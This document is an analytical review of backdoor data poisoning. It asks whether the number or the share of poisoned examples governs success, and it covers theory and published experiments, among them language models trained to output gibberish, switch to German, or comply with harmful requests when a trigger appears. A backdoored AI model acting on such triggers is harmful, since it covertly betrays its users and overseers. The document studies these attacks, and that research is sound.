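Suppose an attacker takes ordinary spam, adds an invisible pixel or an odd character to each message, and gets the messages into a filter's training set labelled as legitimate. The filter learns to accept anything that carries the mark and treats all other mail as before. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) uses this example to introduce a theory of backdoors in which the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the training data.

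The case for treating backdoors separately from other poisoning has four premises. First, the bounds on the share limit a learner's error averaged over clean inputs. Second, a trigger is so rare that it lies outside the support, the set of inputs that the clean distribution produces. Third, clean examples therefore provide no information about triggered inputs. Fourth, a flexible model can fit the clean and the poisoned examples at once. The first premise is true, but the other three hold only under certain conditions.

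### Triggers that clean data rarely contain

Under the Kearns–Li bound on malicious noise, an attacker who poisons 250 of 100 million examples can force an average error of only about 0.00025%. A successful backdoor does not contradict the bound, because the average excludes inputs that the clean distribution never produces, such as those containing the trigger.

The premise about support is too strict for text, since almost any string has some tiny chance of appearing on the web. It is more useful to count the clean examples that contain the trigger. If a share p of them do, the corpus has about pn clean occurrences of the trigger and k poisoned ones. A tag that appears in one document per billion will probably not occur in a corpus of 100 million documents. A phrase that appears in one per million will occur about 100 times in that corpus, and about 10,000 times in a corpus of 10 billion.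 An attacker's 250 documents would outnumber the clean uses of the phrase in the smaller corpus, but make up only about 2% of all its uses in the larger one.

When n is well above k/p, the attacker has to add poison in proportion to the corpus, as with the supplier's invoices under malicious noise. An attacker who can choose the trigger can avoid this by inventing a string that nobody else writes. Someone who wants the model to misbehave whenever a particular politician or product is mentioned cannot do this, because the amount of clean text about the subject grows with the corpus.

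Clean examples influence the model even when the trigger is invented, and they can help the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Pallakonda and colleagues planted hidden tool calls in a language model and found that benign examples kept the backdoor conditional on its trigger. If the poisoned examples outnumbered the benign ones, the backdoor behaviour stopped being hidden.

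Models also generalise to inputs they have not seen. A language model is trained on many documents in which the text continues normally after a typing error, a serial number or a stray bit of markup. It may learn from them that an unfamiliar tag does not affect the text that follows, and the poisoned examples then have to overcome this default. More clean data could strengthen the default, and the number of poisoned examples needed would then rise with n, though perhaps slowly.

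### Room for a second rule

Some learners cannot fit certain backdoors. One example is the filter that accepts a message only if it meets every condition on a list. An attacker may want it to accept any spam that carries a certain mark, but adding a condition can only make the filter reject more messages. To let the marked spam through, the learner would have to remove the conditions that also stop unmarked spam, and the damage would be obvious. The opposite backdoor, which blocks legitimate mail that carries the mark, needs only one extra condition.

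The backdoors that Manoj and Blum study depend on a property they call memorisation capacity. This is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a class of rules can label in any way while still agreeing with the true rule on clean inputs with probability 1. They prove that such a backdoor is possible if the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one, and impossible if it is zero.

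A linear classifier with more features than it needs has plenty of this capacity. If the clean data use only 50 of 1,000 dimensions, the other 950 are spare, and an attacker can plant a separate backdoor in each. The attacker may not need to know which dimensions are spare, because when there are enough of them, a trigger that points in a random direction will lie mostly outside the dimensions in use.

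If clean data cover the whole region of possible inputs, a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has no spare capacity, because any change to the boundary would also change the labels of some clean inputs. But full coverage doesn't protect every class of rules. Manoj and Blum also consider rules that divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into intervals with alternating labels. If the learner allows more intervals than the true rule needs, it can use the extra ones to change the labels of single points, each of which has probability zero even though the clean data cover the whole range.

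When the capacity is there, the number of poisoned examples required is at most of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε′,

where d is the VC dimension, ε′ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attempt fails. The size of the clean training set does not appear. For d = 20, ε′ = 5% and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 500, up to a constant factor, whether there are ten thousand clean examples or a billion.

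The proof applies PAC learning to the poisoned examples, which are a random sample of triggered inputs, all with the label the attacker wants. To the learner, they are correctly labelled data from a second distribution. Any rule that fits enough of them will, with high probability, also give the attacker's label to most other triggered inputs. Clean examples narrow down the rules that fit the whole training set, but spare capacity guarantees that at least one remains.

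This explains how n can drop out of the calculation, but not why the number for a language model is as low as 250. A large neural network has an enormous VC dimension, so the formula would give an enormous number of poisoned examples. That number is only an upper limit on what the attacker needs, and it allows for the hardest rules in the class.

A particular trigger may be much easier to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that any training procedure that installs a backdoor through the labels of poisoned data also learns the trigger rule, so the number of examples needed depends on how hard that rule is to learn. In tests on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the attacked model and a defender with labelled examples could learn a rule based on a single secret position. When the rule was designed to be as hard to learn as a cryptographic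 problem, neither did better than chance. A short fixed tag is presumably among the easiest rules to learn.

Manoj and Blum's theorem also assumes that the learner fits every training example, which a learner that limits the size of its weights may not be able to do. They show that no linear classifier within a suitable weight limit fits the whole training set with the required margin if there is enough poison and the trigger changes each input by less than the clean data's distance from the boundary. The developer can then tell that something is wrong. Even a milder penalty on large weights can change the outcome as the training set grows.

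### One weight in a logistic regression

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present in an input, and converts the total z into a probability, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose one feature, the trigger, appears only in the k poisoned examples, which all have the attacker's label. For simplicity, assume the other features of those examples add nothing to the total. The model then gives the attacker's label a probability of σ(w) when the input contains the trigger, where w is the trigger's weight.

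Training minimises the average loss over all n examples plus a penalty of λw²/2, where λ is the regularisation strength. Each poisoned example has a loss of ln(1 + e⁻ʷ), and the loss on clean examples does not depend on w. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(k/n)σ(−w) = λw.

The left side is the pull of the poisoned examples towards a larger weight, and the right side is the pull of the penalty back towards zero. With k = 250 and λ = 0.001, the weight is about 0.78 at n = 100,000, so the model gives the attacker's answer with a probability of 69%. At n = 10 million, the weight is about 0.012 and the probability is 50.3%. The extra clean examples contain no evidence against the backdoor, and they weaken it only because the loss is an average, so the 250 poisoned examples count for less while the penalty stays the same.

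Now let λ = 100/n, so that the penalty shrinks as the data grow. The equation becomes

kσ(−w) = 100w,

and n disappears. The weight is about 0.78 at both sizes.

Solving the original equation for k shows how many poisoned examples the attacker needs for a given weight:

k = λn × w(1 + eʷ).

A weight of 3, which makes the attacker's answer 95% likely, requires k to be about 63λn. This is a constant share of the data if λ is fixed, and a constant number of examples if λ is proportional to 1/n.

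| Training set size n | Weight with k = 250, λ = 0.001 | Weight with k = 250, λ = 100/n | k for a weight of 3, λ = 0.001 | k for a weight of 3, λ = 100/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 63,000 | 6,300 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.012 | 0.78 | 630,000 | 6,300 |

Both choices of λ are plausible. A developer might tune λ on a small data set and keep the same value for larger ones. Some software adds a fixed penalty to the sum of the losses instead of their average, which is the same as making λ proportional to 1/n. Larger data sets also tend to need less regularisation. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) examines the role of λ in other classifiers by gradually raising the weight of the poisoned examples in training and measuring how fast the loss on them falls.

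The same model shows what happens when the trigger also occurs in clean examples. Suppose pn clean examples contain it, all with the normal label, and there is no penalty. The best weight is then

w = ln(k/(pn)).

With 250 poisoned examples, the weight is 3.2 if the trigger has 10 clean occurrences, zero if it has 250, and −3.7 if it has 10,000. In the last case, the model confidently gives the normal answer. An attacker who uses a trigger from ordinary text therefore needs to poison a constant share of the examples that contain it, even if nothing else in the training method counteracts the backdoor.

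### One pass of gradient descent

A developer who pretrains a language model does not usually search for the exact minimum of a penalised loss. The model goes through the corpus roughly once, and after each batch of text, gradient descent adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. In the logistic example, with one example per step and no penalty, a clean example leaves the trigger's weight unchanged. A poisoned example raises it by

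rσ(−w),

where r is the learning rate, the size of the adjustment. If the weight starts at zero, then after k poisoned examples it is close to the solution of

w + eʷ = 1 + rk.

With r = 0.1, the weight is about 2.2 after 100 poisoned examples, 3.1 after 250 and 3.9 after 500. These weights give the attacker's answer probabilities of 90%, 96% and 98%. The result is the same whether the training set contains a hundred thousand clean examples or ten billion, and whether the poisoned ones come early or late. This fits the observation by Souly and colleagues that backdoors in models of different sizes became effective after a similar number of poisoned documents.

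The calculation can also include a default learned from clean text. Suppose the other features of a triggered input add up to −c, so the model initially favours the normal answer. The poisoned examples then have to push the weight further, but each has a larger effect, because gradient descent makes bigger adjustments when a model is confidently wrong. The model needs 250 poisoned examples to reach a 96% probability of the attacker's answer if it starts out undecided, about 310 if it starts out 99.3% sure of the normal answer (c = 5), and about 360 if it starts out 99.995% sure (c = 10). If c rose in proportion to the logarithm of n, the number of poisoned examples needed would rise at the same slow rate.

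Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, changes the result by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. Here it multiplies each weight by 1 − rλ, so with r = 0.1 and λ = 0.001 the trigger's weight loses 0.01% per step. If 250 poisoned examples are spread evenly over a training set of 100,000, they are 400 steps apart, and the weight loses about 4% between one and the next. In a training set of 10 million they are 40,000 steps apart, and it loses about 98%. A single poisoned example adds at most 0.05 to the weight, so in the larger set the backdoor fades almost completely before the next one arrives, and the average weight settles near the 0.012 from the penalised equation.

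If the developer reduces λ in proportion to 1/n, the weight decays by 4% between poisoned examples whatever the size of the training set, and the number of poisoned examples matters again. Decay also makes their timing matter. With λ = 0.001, an attacker who gets all 250 examples into one stretch of the data can push the weight to about 3.1, but only 37% of that is left after another 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. The weight would survive if that stretch came near the end of training.

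Whether a constant number of poisoned examples is enough thus depends on the training method as well as the data. The same 250 examples can plant a lasting backdoor or almost none, depending on whether anything pulls the weight back between one poisoned example and the next. In a neural network, clean examples can do this even without weight decay, because the backdoor shares parameters with the model's ordinary behaviour. Averaging over larger batches also reduces each poisoned example's effect unless the developer raises the learning rate to compensate. The logistic example shows that a constant number can be enough, and under which settings, but we can't use it to predict the number for a language model.

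### How strong the trigger must be

Theorists have also studied how much a triggered input must differ from a clean one. In images, a trigger's strength might be the brightness of a patch. Text has no equally obvious measure, so these results apply to language models only by analogy.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analyse a trigger that shifts each poisoned input by a fixed amount. They show that the error on triggered inputs, from the attacker's point of view, is at most

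(1/η) × (error on the poisoned data) + bias.

The factor 1/η appears because triggered inputs make up a share η of the training data. Even if all the model's errors fell on them, their error rate would be only 1/η times the overall rate. The bias comes from overlap between clean and triggered inputs.

When overlap is negligible, the number of poisoned examples the bound requires depends on how fast the learner's overall error falls as n grows. If the error falls as 1/n, the first term is proportional to (n/k) × (1/n) = 1/k, so a constant number of poisoned examples is enough. If the error falls only as 1/√n, the term is proportional to √n/k, and the bound guarantees success only if k grows as √n. The paper quotes this slower rate, or worse, for common smoothing methods with two or more input dimensions. An attack may still succeed with fewer examples than the bound requires. Wang and colleagues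 did not determine when a vanishing share is enough, but they conjectured that the answer depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm.

The overlap between clean and triggered inputs depends on whether clean data vary in the trigger's direction. If they don't vary at all (the off-support case), a trigger of any strength works, given enough data and a fixed poisoned share. If the clean data are normally distributed, some clean inputs will resemble triggered ones, and the trigger's strength must grow as √(ln n), an increase of only about 18% between n = 100,000 and n = 10 million.

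Seddik and Seddik ask how much stronger the trigger must become as the poisoned share η shrinks. In their model, the clean data form two normal clusters, and the classifier is either linear or has one extra unit that responds to the square of a feature. The linear classifier gives the trigger's direction a weight proportional to ηα, where α is the trigger's strength. The trigger shifts a test input by α in that direction, so the input's score changes in proportion to ηα². To keep the success rate constant, α must therefore grow as η^(−1/2).

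The extra unit can learn to detect the trigger. Its coefficient is proportional to ηα², and its response to a triggered input is proportional to α², so the trigger changes the score in proportion to ηα⁴. The required trigger strength α therefore grows only as η^(−1/4) when η shrinks. In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack success rate (ASR) was 97% with feature learning and 15% without it.

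Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for why the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant in language models. But with k constant, η falls as 1/n, and the trigger must still strengthen in proportion to n^(1/4). The largest corpus in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues was about 22 times as large as the smallest. Over that range, a feature-learning model would need a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, and a linear model one about 4.7 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues attacked all the language models with the same trigger.

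In this model, an attacker who cannot strengthen the trigger must poison a constant share of the data, with or without feature learning. This is because the model assumes that clean data vary in every direction, including the trigger's, and that training data are unlimited, so the number of examples does not appear in the equations. The experiments tested no poisoned share below 1% of one class, which is thousands of times the share in the largest language-model runs.

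Strengthening the trigger in the training data can also make an attack less successful. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (May 2026), Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues studied an attacker who can use any trigger strength in the training data but must use a fixed, modest strength afterwards, for example because a sticker on a road sign can't be too conspicuous. They analysed regularised linear classifiers in which the number of dimensions is within a constant factor of the number of examples. As the training trigger became stronger, the attack success rate rose to a peak and then fell.

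The logistic example helps explain the decline. When the trigger is very strong in training, a small weight on it is enough to fit the poisoned examples, so training does little to increase that weight further. With such a small weight, the weaker trigger used in the attack has too little effect on the model's output. Accuracy on clean inputs improved as the training trigger grew stronger, because the poisoned examples interfered less with the rest of the data. Flynn and colleagues saw the same patterns in a neural network trained on two classes of small photographs with 5% of the data poisoned.

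For squared loss, their formula puts the peak at a training strength roughly proportional to η^(−1/2). It implies that if the share falls by a factor of 100, the best training trigger is about ten times as strong, and the trigger's greatest possible influence on the classifier falls by a factor of about ten. In this setting, where regularisation stays fixed as n grows, an attack with a constant number of poisoned examples therefore weakens even at the best strength. The most effective triggers again lay in directions where clean data vary least.

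### Early counts from image models

Well before anyone tested large language models, experiments suggested that a small number of poisoned examples could be enough. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) noted in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that earlier research often gave the attacker a large share of the data, such as 20%. They attacked face recognition systems using a data set of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and reported the number of images they added.

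When the trigger was a single photograph with slight random noise, five poisoned copies were enough to make the system identify every new noisy copy as the wrong person, in all ten repetitions. A trigger that had to work on anyone's face, a particular pair of purple sunglasses added digitally, needed more poisoned images. With 57 of them, about 0.01% of the data, the attack success rate (ASR) was around 90%.

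The number of images needed varied greatly with the trigger. When the researchers made the glasses faint in the training images to hide them from human inspectors, 57 images were still enough for the purple sunglasses. With large black-framed reading glasses, 57 images gave an ASR of 7%, and the attack needed about ten times as many to work equally well. Chen and colleagues suggested that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they changed a larger area of the face.

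Some of these attacks also worked on a network in which every layer but the last had been trained on clean faces and then frozen. Five copies of a single photograph were still enough, and a faint random pattern succeeded almost every time with 11 poisoned images. A faint cartoon needed 1,154 images to succeed more than 90% of the time, compared with 230 on a different network trained from scratch. Learning new features during the attack therefore helps with some triggers but is not always necessary.

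These counts do not show whether the number or the share mattered, because the data set stayed the same size. The training method also altered the share, because each pass through the data used 90 images per person to balance the classes, however many the data set contained. If the target person had 100 clean images, 57 poisoned ones would supply about 33 of those 90. Adding photographs of the target would reduce that number, but adding photographs of other people would not change it.

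Carlini and Terzis (2021) did vary the size of the training set in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They attacked models that learn from web data to match images with their captions. When 300 of 3 million training images were poisoned, or 0.01%, a small patch in the corner of an image made the model choose the attacker's label about half the time.

They then kept the number of poisoned images at 300 and trained models of the same design on datasets of 50,000 to 3 million images. The poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, but the backdoor's strength hardly changed. They measured this strength by how similarly the model represented two unrelated images once both had the patch, because measuring ASR directly would have required far more training runs. With 75 poisoned images, the attack worked equally well on datasets of up to a million images but was weaker at 2 and 3 million.

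So 300 images were enough throughout the range, although the minimum rose from at most 75 for the smaller data sets to somewhat more for the largest. That increase is much less than proportional, since 75 images kept working while the data set grew twentyfold. Each model went through its data 30 times, so it processed 300 poisoned images 9,000 times in total, whatever the size of the data set. The gradient-descent calculation predicts that the number of poisoned images will matter under this condition.

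An attack without a trigger gave a less clear result. Carlini and Terzis tried to make a model mislabel one particular image by adding copies of it with false captions to the training data. Three copies among 3 million images succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 among 15 million succeeded only 20% of the time. If only the number of copies mattered, 15 should have worked at least as well as three, although the two data sets also differed in content.

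The researchers also tested the premise that the model needs enough capacity to learn a second rule. On the set of 3 million images, a model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and models with 30 million always did.

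## The experiments that found a near-constant number

In 2021 Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned images at 300 while increasing the size of their training set sixtyfold. Researchers who attacked language models over the next few years did not vary the amount of training data and, as Souly and colleagues point out, often reported the amount of poisoned data only as a percentage.

### Attacks tested at one size of training set

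In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned the data for instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning in which a model learns from many tasks phrased as written instructions. Their trigger was the name of a film character, and the poisoned examples trained the model to treat any text containing it as positive. With 100 mislabelled examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misjudged an average of 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the character, across thirteen tasks it had never trained on. When the attacker could use only correctly labelled examples, the error rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

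Wan and colleagues used a training set with about 500 examples from each of ten tasks, so 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of it. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 20 to 400 but kept the amount of clean data the same, so their result does not show whether the attack's success depends on the number or the share.

A year later, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) attacked pretraining and set the attacker's budget as a percentage of the tokens, 0.1%. They said this would mean a billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion. Their own corpus had 100 billion tokens, so they planted 100 million. After they fine-tuned the models into chatbots on clean data, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. The most reliable one made the model answer with gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

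Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack with 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of the training data poisoned. It clearly worked at 0.001%, which is one million tokens, and above. They trained all five model sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, so these results also cannot show whether the attack depends on the share or the number of poisoned examples.

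### The same poison in larger and larger corpora

Souly and colleagues used the same kind of attack in October 2025 but fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500, scattered at random through the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They ran each of the eight combinations of model size and corpus size at all three poison counts, with three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

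They measured success by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. If a model gave every token it wrote a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity would be 20. In general it is

exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability of each token. The researchers took 300 passages that the models had not trained on, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had by then become noticeably worse. In the curves that Anthropic published, continuations without the trigger stayed at about 50 or below.

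The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded on every model with 250. The table shows the results for 250 documents in corpora of the standard size. The last three columns are approximate readings from Anthropic's curves, which average the three runs.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Training completed when perplexity began to rise | Poisoned documents seen by then | Increase in perplexity by the end |
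|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

The smallest model was the hardest to attack, even though its poisoned share was about 22 times that of the largest. If the share determined success, the smallest model should have been the easiest. Its backdoor appeared last and was the weakest at the end of training, though still well above the threshold. With 500 documents, this difference disappeared. All four models began to produce gibberish between about a quarter and half of the way through training, and they finished with increases of roughly 355 to 460.

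The failure at 100 documents fits these curves. In the 250-document runs, models had seen 100 poisoned documents after 40% of their training, and none showed the backdoor by then. The effect seems to appear quite suddenly between 100 and 200 documents, so an attacker who inserts slightly too few may get almost no effect.

The perplexity figure is an average over all the continuations, so an increase of 240 could mean that every continuation was somewhat garbled or that some were gibberish and others were normal. The weaker result for the smallest model therefore does not mean that its backdoor worked half as often.

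In each of the eight combinations, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, so the number needed grew by at most a factor of 2.5 while the corpus grew by a factor of 43, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If the number needed grows as nᵃ, where n is the corpus size, then 43ᵃ can be no more than 2.5, so a is below about 0.25. That rules out a constant share (a = 1) and growth with the square root of n (a = 0.5) across this series of models. Slower growth, such as n to the power 0.2, would also fit these results.

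### More clean data for a model of the same size

This calculation doesn't separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size, because the larger models were trained on larger corpora. Wan and colleagues had already found that model size alone can make poisoning easier or harder, depending on the attack. With the same 100 poisoned examples and the same clean data, their 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million parameters. In a different attack, which tried to spoil the model's answers on any task, the largest model was the most resistant, with scores falling by 25 points, compared with 37 for the smallest.

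When only corpus size changed, the 600-million-parameter models trained on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens all began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents. At 2 billion parameters, the range was roughly 100 to 200 for all three corpora.

Combining the poison counts with the corpus sizes gives a wider comparison. For the smallest model, 500 poisoned documents in 6 billion tokens is one for every 12 million tokens, and 250 in 24 billion is one for every 96 million. The model trained on the larger corpus had therefore seen eight times as much clean text by the time it had seen a given number of poisoned documents. If the number of poisoned documents needed grew with the square root of the amount of clean text, this model would need nearly three times as many. The curves rise at points too close together for that, although three runs per setting are too few to rule out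 a small difference.

The curves also suggest that larger models were slightly easier to poison in these experiments. The 2-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens seems to have needed somewhat fewer poisoned documents than the 600-million-parameter model trained on a similar amount, 24 billion. Model size could therefore be hiding a slight dilution effect in the main series. Nobody varied the amount of training text for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, so the direct evidence at a fixed model size comes only from the two smallest models, over a fourfold range of corpus sizes.

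### A second backdoor in a half-trained model

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour to plant, and training a model from scratch is expensive. Souly and colleagues therefore tested the backdoor that switches a model from English to German by resuming the training of an existing model. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved copies from many stages of training and everything needed to continue from them. In each poisoned sequence, the trigger appeared at a random point in an English text and the next 300 tokens were in German.

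They started from a copy saved halfway through pretraining and continued for 300 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 sequences, with between 0.1% and 5% of the sequences poisoned. The model reached its 300th poisoned sequence after training on about 6,000 sequences at the 5% rate and about 300,000 at the 0.1% rate. ASR nevertheless followed roughly the same curve in all the runs when plotted against the number of poisoned sequences. The researchers also tested phrases that looked like the trigger, to check that the model did not switch to German at anything unusual, and it mostly stayed in English.

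Another experiment tested whether long training on clean text makes a model's normal behaviour harder to change, so that an attacker needs more poison. The researchers used copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, the last almost at the end of pretraining. By my arithmetic, these copies had trained on about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens.

They then trained each copy at the same learning rate on batches of only poisoned sequences. All three had a high attack success rate after about four batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect.

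Four such batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed constant within each experiment but differed greatly between experiments. The researchers suspect it differed partly because a model learns less from each poisoned example when many arrive in the same batch. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of spreading the documents.

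### Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes so little compute that researchers can vary n over a wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, but it still refused other harmful requests. They trained for one pass through the data, with the poisoned examples mixed in at random, and repeated each setting five times.

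The attack success rate depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the training set grew a hundredfold. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent. It refused 93% of requests that contained a phrase similar to the trigger.

This model's scores on ordinary test questions fell, from 95% to 75% on one set of easy science questions. But fine-tuning on 1,000 unpoisoned examples reduced the score to 50%, so the poison was not the cause. The researchers attribute part of the loss to the format of the fine-tuning data, which contained no multiple-choice questions.

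They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through an online service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but the attack needed more poisoned examples than it did on Llama. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so the reason for this difference is unknown.

The clearest figures come from planting the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The clean data were questions with English answers, and each poisoned example added the trigger to a question and gave the answer in German. ASR passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest set and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. If the attack had needed a constant share, the largest set would have required 5,000 to 9,000 poisoned examples.

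The number needed can thus have grown by at most a factor of 1.8 as n grew a hundredfold, whereas square-root growth would have multiplied it by ten. These results cannot rule out growth proportional to log n, which would have multiplied it by about 1.7. The evidence is also thinnest at 100,000 examples, the size that matters most, where cost limited the researchers to one run for most poison counts and two for 40, 50 and 60. They ran each setting two or three times at the two smaller sizes.

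### Formulas fitted to the success rates

Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression to describe the trend. This method searches through many possible formulas, built here from addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms, and looks for a simple one that fits the measurements. For the German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, it produced

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9ᵏ).

Taking logarithms twice gives the number of poisoned examples needed for a chosen ASR:

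k = ln[ln(n/2)/ln(1/ASR)]/ln(1/0.9).

The training set's size appears only inside a logarithm of a logarithm. As n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, ln(n/2) rises from 6.2 to 10.8. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the exponent in the first formula by 0.9, so about five more offset this rise.

The formula for harmful requests on Llama has a similar form:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ).

The table gives the values of k that the two formulas imply for an ASR of 80%. For comparison, the last two columns start from 32 examples and apply faster rates of growth.

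| Training set size n | Llama, harmful requests | GPT-3.5-turbo, German | Growth as √n | Constant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 35 | 101 | 320 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 37 | 320 | 3,200 |

The values these formulas give are unreliable. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the formula gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the experiments required 50 to 90. Rounding may explain much of the gap, because changing 0.9 to 0.95 would roughly double the results. The formulas are more useful for showing how slowly k grows.

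Even the slow growth may not be real. The researchers' rule was to pick the simplest adequate formula that included n, k and ASR together, so n could have entered the fine-tuning formulas even if it had no effect. With no poison, the GPT-3.5-turbo formula gives an ASR of 2/n, which is 0.2% at n = 1,000 and 0.002% at n = 100,000. Part of the formula's dependence on n is therefore at success rates too small for the experiments to measure.

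The formula for the Pythia runs leaves n out, despite the rule:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37ᵏ).

The formula reaches 80% at k ≈ 3.2, which makes sense only if k counts batches of poisoned sequences instead of single sequences. This suggests that the formula describes the experiment with the three saved copies. If so, the formula supports the finding that n has no effect in pretraining only over a fourfold range in the amount of earlier clean training. The runs from scratch are stronger evidence for the same finding.

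The choice of formula depends on the exact data and on which mathematical operations the search allows. Souly and colleagues call the results "scaling trends" rather than "scaling laws", a term that usually describes formulas researchers have checked over many orders of magnitude.

### Which clean data grew

In the harmful-request experiments, Souly and colleagues used three kinds of data: harmful requests with the trigger, paired with a compliant answer (the poisoned examples); harmful requests without the trigger, paired with a refusal; and ordinary harmless instructions. They always included as many refusals as poisoned examples. When they enlarged the training set and kept the number of poisoned examples fixed, they therefore added only harmless instructions unrelated to the poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals, a training set of 1,000 had 800 harmless instructions,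 and one of 100,000 had 99,800.

The poisoned share of the whole training set fell from 10% to 0.1%, but the poisoned share of the examples about harmful requests stayed at 50%. These runs therefore show that adding unrelated data hardly weakens the backdoor. They did not test the effect of adding thousands of refusals, which a company might do to make its model safer.

More refusals would not necessarily protect the model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones can strengthen a backdoor. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German words, for a user named Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users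 without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Longer training did not explain the change, since training on only the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps as the mixture had no effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest instead that the clean lists single out the name as the cue for German. The name and the task of continuing a list always occur together in the poisoned examples, so either could be the cue, but the clean lists contain the task without the name. Unrelated instructions, which do not provide this contrast, did not produce the effect by themselves and weakened it when the researchers added them to the mixture.

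The same thing happened in a small image classifier. After training on data that included 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch, the classifier gave the attacker's answer because of the patch for 9.8% of test digits from classes the attacker had not mislabelled. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%. In these experiments, reducing the poisoned share made the attack more effective, although Clarke and colleagues found that it still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

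Their poisoned lists are a much fainter signal than the open examples of compliance in the Llama experiments. Those examples worked with few refusals for contrast, so extra refusals might do little there to help or hinder the attack. The German-switching runs on GPT-3.5-turbo are a better test because all the added data were questions like the poisoned ones, but without the trigger and with English answers. The number of poisoned examples needed still stayed between 50 and 90. The pretraining corpora also grew by adding ordinary text that continued normally, and the gibberish backdoor had to override that normal continuation.

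None of these experiments deliberately added clean examples that contained the trigger. Such examples directly contradict the backdoor, and in the logistic regression model the attacker has to match their number with poisoned examples. The finding of a near-constant number therefore applies to backdoors that the clean data don't contradict.

### Other experiments and the limits of the range

Two later studies of fine-tuning found the same pattern over narrower ranges. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) tested another backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests, using Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. With training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the attack became effective at around 50 poisoned examples. Above that number, the models complied about five times as often when the trigger was present as when it was absent.

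*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used poisoning to make a model reveal passages from its fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned examples, one model reproduced 6.5–7.5% of the passages almost word for word and another reproduced 6.0–6.3%, whether the training set had 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. Without poisoned examples, the figures were below 2%. The training set sizes varied only fourfold, but the result suggests that the pattern extends beyond gibberish, changes of language and compliance.

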